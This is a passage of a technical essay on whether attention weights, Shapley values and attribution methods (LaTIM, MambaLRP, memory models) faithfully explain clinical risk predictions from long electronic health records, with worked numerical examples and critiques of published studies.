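| 10 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 54 | 4.0 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.9% |
| 16,000 | 9.7 | 0.06% |

Training on long records can widen the gap between a decisive event's attention score and the scores of other events, so attention doesn't have to be spread evenly across the record. But a network trained on short records may give a decisive event very little weight in a long one.

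One might hope that contributions and deletion effects come closer together when every weight is tiny. They don't. Take the simple model of the first section, in which each visit has its own score $s_j$ and the log-odds is a constant plus the weighted average $c=\sum_j\alpha_j s_j$. If deleting a visit only rescales the other weights, the log-odds falls by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(s_j-c)$$

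while the visit's contribution is $\alpha_j s_j$. The sign of the deletion effect depends on whether the visit's score is above or below the patient's own average. In a record of 1,000 equally weighted visits with an average score of 2, a visit with a score of 1 contributes +0.001, but deleting it raises the log-odds by 0.001. If the record has 400 such visits, they contribute +0.40 together, and deleting them all raises the log-odds by 0.67. For a very sick patient, a long run of moderately bad visits can therefore look harmful in the list of contributions even though the model would predict a higher risk without it.

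### Repetition

Hospitals often copy chronic diagnoses from one visit to the next, partly for billing. Suppose a record lists hypertension at ten visits, and removing all ten copies would lower the log-odds by 1.0. Two networks could have learned different rules that both fit this description:

| Rule | Shapley value of each copy | Effect of deleting one copy | Effect of deleting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
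| Add 0.1 for every copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Add 1.0 if there is at least one copy | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The Shapley values are the same under both rules. Deleting one event at a time distinguishes the rules, but makes hypertension look irrelevant under the second. Under both rules, a single heart attack contributing +0.3 would rank above every copy of hypertension, although hypertension as a whole contributes more than three times as much. Measuring the diagnosis's full contribution requires deleting all of its copies together.

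### Volume

Nobody will read 1,364 contributions one by one, so the software has to group them, and the grouping changes the ranking. Suppose a record includes these contributions to the predicted risk of death:

| | Contributions | Largest single one | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 40 of +0.02 | 0.02 | +0.80 | 0.80 |
| Heart attack | 1 of +0.50 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
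| Creatinine | 15 of +0.10, 15 of −0.08 | 0.10 | +0.30 | 2.70 |

Ranking by largest single contribution puts the heart attack first, ranking by sum puts hypertension first, and ranking by the sum of absolute values puts creatinine first. Only the ordinary sums add up to the log-odds, but they don't show that creatinine pushed the prediction strongly in both directions. The ranking also depends on how contributions are grouped. If the 40 copies of hypertension are spread evenly over eight years and the software reports each year separately, hypertension becomes eight entries of +0.10 and the heart attack moves to the top.

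Researchers can also let a model choose the groups, as *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025) does for intensive care variables. One learned group, labelled "cardiovascular, multiorgan variables", combines the heart drug dobutamine with vitamin B, the iron marker ferritin and the opioid antidote naloxone. A doctor would struggle to interpret a single contribution for that group. Variables also moved between groups during training, so a group's total contribution would depend on when training stopped.

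Grouping the inputs before training may be better, because each contribution then belongs to something the network received. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (Dippel, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this on the hospital records of 42,820 Swedish patients. With repeated measurements from the same day merged, the transformer's area under the precision-recall curve for death within a year was 0.582, compared with 0.574 without merging. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so shortening the input does not seem to have hurt performance. The records were fairly short, though, with a median of 153 events.

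### How errors vary with the record

Wornow and colleagues measured how prediction errors vary with the length, repetition and timing of records. They pretrained 16 models on the records of 2.5 million patients. The models' architectures were two transformers (GPT and Llama), Mamba, and Hyena, which is based on long convolutions. Depending on the model, the input was limited to a patient's latest 512 to roughly 16,000 events. A logistic regression then used the model's final state to predict the risk of each of 14 outcomes, including readmission, abnormal blood tests and new diagnoses.

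With 16,000 events, Mamba's lead over the best earlier model averaged 0.03 in AUC. It was ahead in all 14 tasks, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only six. Celiac disease accounted for more than 40% of the average gain, and only 13 patients in the test set developed it. With 1,000 events, Mamba's average gain was about 0.01, so most of its advantage appeared only with longer histories. Hyena, however, got much worse beyond 4,000 events.

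Wornow and colleagues measured repetition as the share of a patient's distinct events that occur more than once. The invented patient has five distinct codes, of which only hypertension occurs twice, so the rate is 20%. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't distinguish a copied diagnosis from a repeated blood test. They measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between events. They then divided the patients into quarters by each measure and compared Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

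| | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Mamba with 1,000 events | 0.0644 | 0.0790 | 23% |
| Repetition, Mamba with 16,000 events | 0.0605 | 0.0746 | 23% |
| Irregularity, Mamba with 1,000 events | 0.0693 | 0.0764 | 10% |
| Irregularity, Mamba with 16,000 events | 0.0641 | 0.0723 | 13% |

A longer history lowered the model's error in every quarter of patients ranked by repetition or irregularity. But the error rose from the lowest quarter to the highest at least as steeply as it did with a shorter history, so the model didn't become less sensitive to either property. Wornow and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models with longer histories are more robust to both.

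It is also unclear whether repetition itself causes the errors. The Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. If a model correctly gives every patient in a group a 5% risk, it scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and if the correct risk is 10%, it scores 0.09. Patients with repetitive records are probably sicker, which could raise their scores even if repetition did no harm.

The last property was growing complexity, which Wornow and colleagues measured by computing each model's perplexity at every position in the records of 20,000 patients. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next event is as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely ones. In ordinary text, later words are easier to predict, but in patient records the perplexity rose with position. Wornow and colleagues suggest that this happens because diseases become more complex and varied with age. Selection could also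 explain part of the rise, since only patients with long records have late positions, and these patients may have been hard to predict from the start. Mamba and Llama had lower perplexity at every position when they could read more of the history.

Explanations needn't get worse in the same places, because contributions can add up exactly to a bad prediction.

### In what sense Mamba is recurrent

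Mamba carries a state of fixed size from one step to the next, as an LSTM does. For one number $h_t$ of that state, and leaving out a direct connection from input to output, the equations are

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t h_t$$

The factors $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ depend only on the current input, whereas the gates of an LSTM also depend on the previous hidden state. Mamba doesn't pass the state through $\tanh$ either. After three steps the output is therefore a sum with one term per step:

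$$y_3=c_3\left(a_3a_2b_1x_1+a_3b_2x_2+b_3x_3\right)$$

In the earlier LSTM example, the check-up left 0.45 in one entry of the cell, but deleting the check-up lowered that entry by only 0.30. In a single Mamba recurrence with the same numbers, deleting the check-up can't change the later factors, so it lowers the state by exactly 0.45.

Even in this example, deleting the hospital stay changes the state by less than the stay's contribution, because the stay's step also multiplied the older memory by 0.9. Without that step, the check-up's part rises from 0.45 to 0.50, so the state falls by 0.20 instead of the 0.25 that the stay contributed. An event in the middle of a record adds to the state and also shrinks what earlier events left there, but its contribution includes only what it adds.

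A complete Mamba model is much harder to interpret. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each event with a few earlier ones, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the result. After the recurrence, a gate scales the output. The model of Wornow and colleagues stacks 24 such layers. From the second layer on, the inputs and the factors $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ already depend on many events.

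### Attribution methods for Mamba

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats products such as $c_3a_3a_2b_1$ as hidden attention weights. A model with 48 layers and 1,024 channels has about 49,000 tables of these weights for a single record.

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, combine the channels so that each layer has one vector for the influence of each input on each output. The SiLU function prevents an exact split. Two inputs of 1 give 0.73 each on their own but 1.76 together, and there is no rule for dividing the extra 0.30 between them. Pitorro and Treviso apply the function to each part separately. In a 48-layer model, the resulting error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. When they trained the model further without SiLU, the error vanished and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4). An exact split within each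 layer may therefore be possible with little loss of quality, though this may not hold for patient records.

In one test on text, the model had to repeat a string of 50 symbols, so the right answer was known. The method found the copied symbol with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention. Translation was harder. On one set of German sentences, the error in matching words to their translations was 0.46 for the best single layer but 0.68 for a version combining all the layers. The combined version is more relevant to patient records because a patient's predicted risk depends on all the layers. Most of the single-layer scores are also vector lengths, which can't show whether an event raised or lowered the prediction.

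On the same sentences, *MambaLRP* (2024), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, had an error of 0.50. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that this method handles the recurrence without difficulty if it treats $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ as constants, but needs special rules for the activation function and the gating. Its scores can therefore differ from deletion effects, as RETAIN's contributions can.

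Pitorro and Treviso also found signs of forgetting in trained models. When Mamba had to list the most frequent words of a passage, its focus on repeated words decayed over time, which may explain why it counted badly. When it had to look up one of two keys, accuracy fell by 38% if the correct key came first. They report a fall of up to 101% with four keys, but accuracy measured in the usual way can't fall by more than 100%, so the exact sizes are doubtful. If Mamba loses early diagnoses in the same way, a faithful explanation would leave them out.

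### Histories compressed into a memory

HyMaTE, the hybrid model of Mottalib and colleagues, passes a patient's events through Mamba blocks and then through self-attention. A final attention layer summarizes the history as a weighted sum of the event vectors. Each vector already mixes information from several events, so the weights are as hard to interpret as attention over an LSTM's hidden states. But the mixing improves the predictions. Without the Mamba blocks, the AUC for death in MIMIC-IV fell from 0.907 to 0.817.

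The evidence for HyMaTE's interpretability consists of one patient's case and one ranking of variables. The model predicted a 93.5% risk of death for an 82-year-old man who died on his fourth day in intensive care. Attention was high at the times when his blood pressure was measured, which is plausible. In the ranking, mean blood pressure comes first, with a score of 4.48, and heart rate second, with 3.22. Mottalib and colleagues derive the ranking from the last layer's weights, but in their equations that layer's inputs are coordinates of the mixed summary. They don't explain how they turn a weight on such a coordinate into a score for heart rate.

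A newer design, *ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model with frozen weights and a memory of 1,024 slots per layer. At each visit, the model reads the full text of the visit together with the old memory, then replaces every slot with a new one. It never rereads earlier visits. The memory is trained to support correct predictions and to give the model's attention the same output as the full history would.

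For predicting which drugs MIMIC-IV patients would receive, the F1 score was 61.9% with this memory and 62.2% with the full history, which took up about 35,000 slots on average. With only 128 slots, the score fell by less than three points. Meng and colleagues also tried longer histories, with about 17 visits on average and up to 69, and got a score of 62.2%. The extra visits did not noticeably lower the score, but this comparison doesn't show that they improved it.

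To check that the memory holds information about the individual patient, Meng and colleagues swapped it:

| Memory | F1 |
|---|---|
| The patient's own | 61.9% |
| Another patient's | 37.1% |
| None | 9.7% |

This is a real deletion test, but it deletes the whole history at once. The drop to 9.7% probably exaggerates the value of the history, since the model did far better with another patient's memory than with none. A model that always had a memory during training may simply work badly without one.

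It is harder to trace a prediction back to one visit. In one published case, the model compressed 15 visits, about 39,000 tokens of text, into its slots and predicted the diagnoses of the next visit. It missed the patient's heart failure, which the same model predicted from the full history. It also wrongly predicted an acute heart attack, which the patient had had at an earlier visit. The slots have no labels, and the model mixes them again each time it rewrites them, so nobody can look up where the information about heart failure was lost.

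One could find out which visit a prediction came from by deleting each visit in turn and rebuilding the memory from that point on. For 15 visits, this takes 105 updates and 15 predictions, or a little over two minutes at the average speeds Meng and colleagues measured for drug prediction. For 69 visits, it takes about 21 minutes. The method requires the original visits, so a hospital that kept only the compressed memory would save storage but could not run this check.

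### When an average describes nobody

Long records also differ from one another, and an average over patients can hide this. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of kidney patients and heart patients, with these average sizes of contribution:

| | Kidney patients | Heart patients | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heart rate | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

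Age ranks first for everyone together, but it ranks second in both groups. The published lists of top variables are averages of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that real rankings differ between groups. *Towards Personalised Patient Risk Prediction Using Temporal Hospital Data Trajectories* (2024) divides intensive care patients into six clusters and trains a separate model to predict death in each. Five of the six models had better F1 scores than a single model for all patients. Age was the most important variable in most clusters, but the importance of some other variables differed greatly. Part of this difference may be noise, because importance would vary somewhat between models trained on different data even if the clusters were random. Repeating the analysis with random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the difference is noise.

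Aguiar, Santos and colleagues (2022) build patient clusters into the network in *Learning of Cluster-based Feature Importance for Electronic Health Record Time-series*. A recurrent encoder with attention over variables and times reads the record, and another part of the network computes the patient's probability of belonging to each cluster. In their diagram, the model samples a cluster and predicts the outcome from that cluster's learned vector. Two patients assigned to the same cluster would then get the same prediction, so a description of the cluster covers everything that the final step uses. The attention is meant to show which variables matter for each cluster, and when. Aguiar and colleagues report that the model beat its competitors by at least 4% on the relevant measures in two medical settings. The importance scores are still based on attention, so they need the same deletion tests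 as any other attention weights.

Patient clusters can be hard to interpret. Mottalib and Beheshti (2026), in *Improving Patient Subtyping on Longitudinal Data using Representations from Mamba-based Architecture*, train a Mamba model to forecast measurements and then cluster patients by its summary vectors. These clusters may be medically meaningful, but the vector coordinates that define their boundaries don't correspond to named variables.

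Researchers could compute comprehensiveness separately for short and long records, or for each of the quarters that Wornow and colleagues used to compare prediction errors. Removing the top 10% of events deletes two events from a record of 20 and 200 from a record of 2,000, while removing the top ten events deletes half of the short record and 0.5% of the long one. Either rule could make explanations look better for one length than for the other. Comparing each result with the effect of deleting random events from the same record would at least show how much of the difference comes from the ranking.
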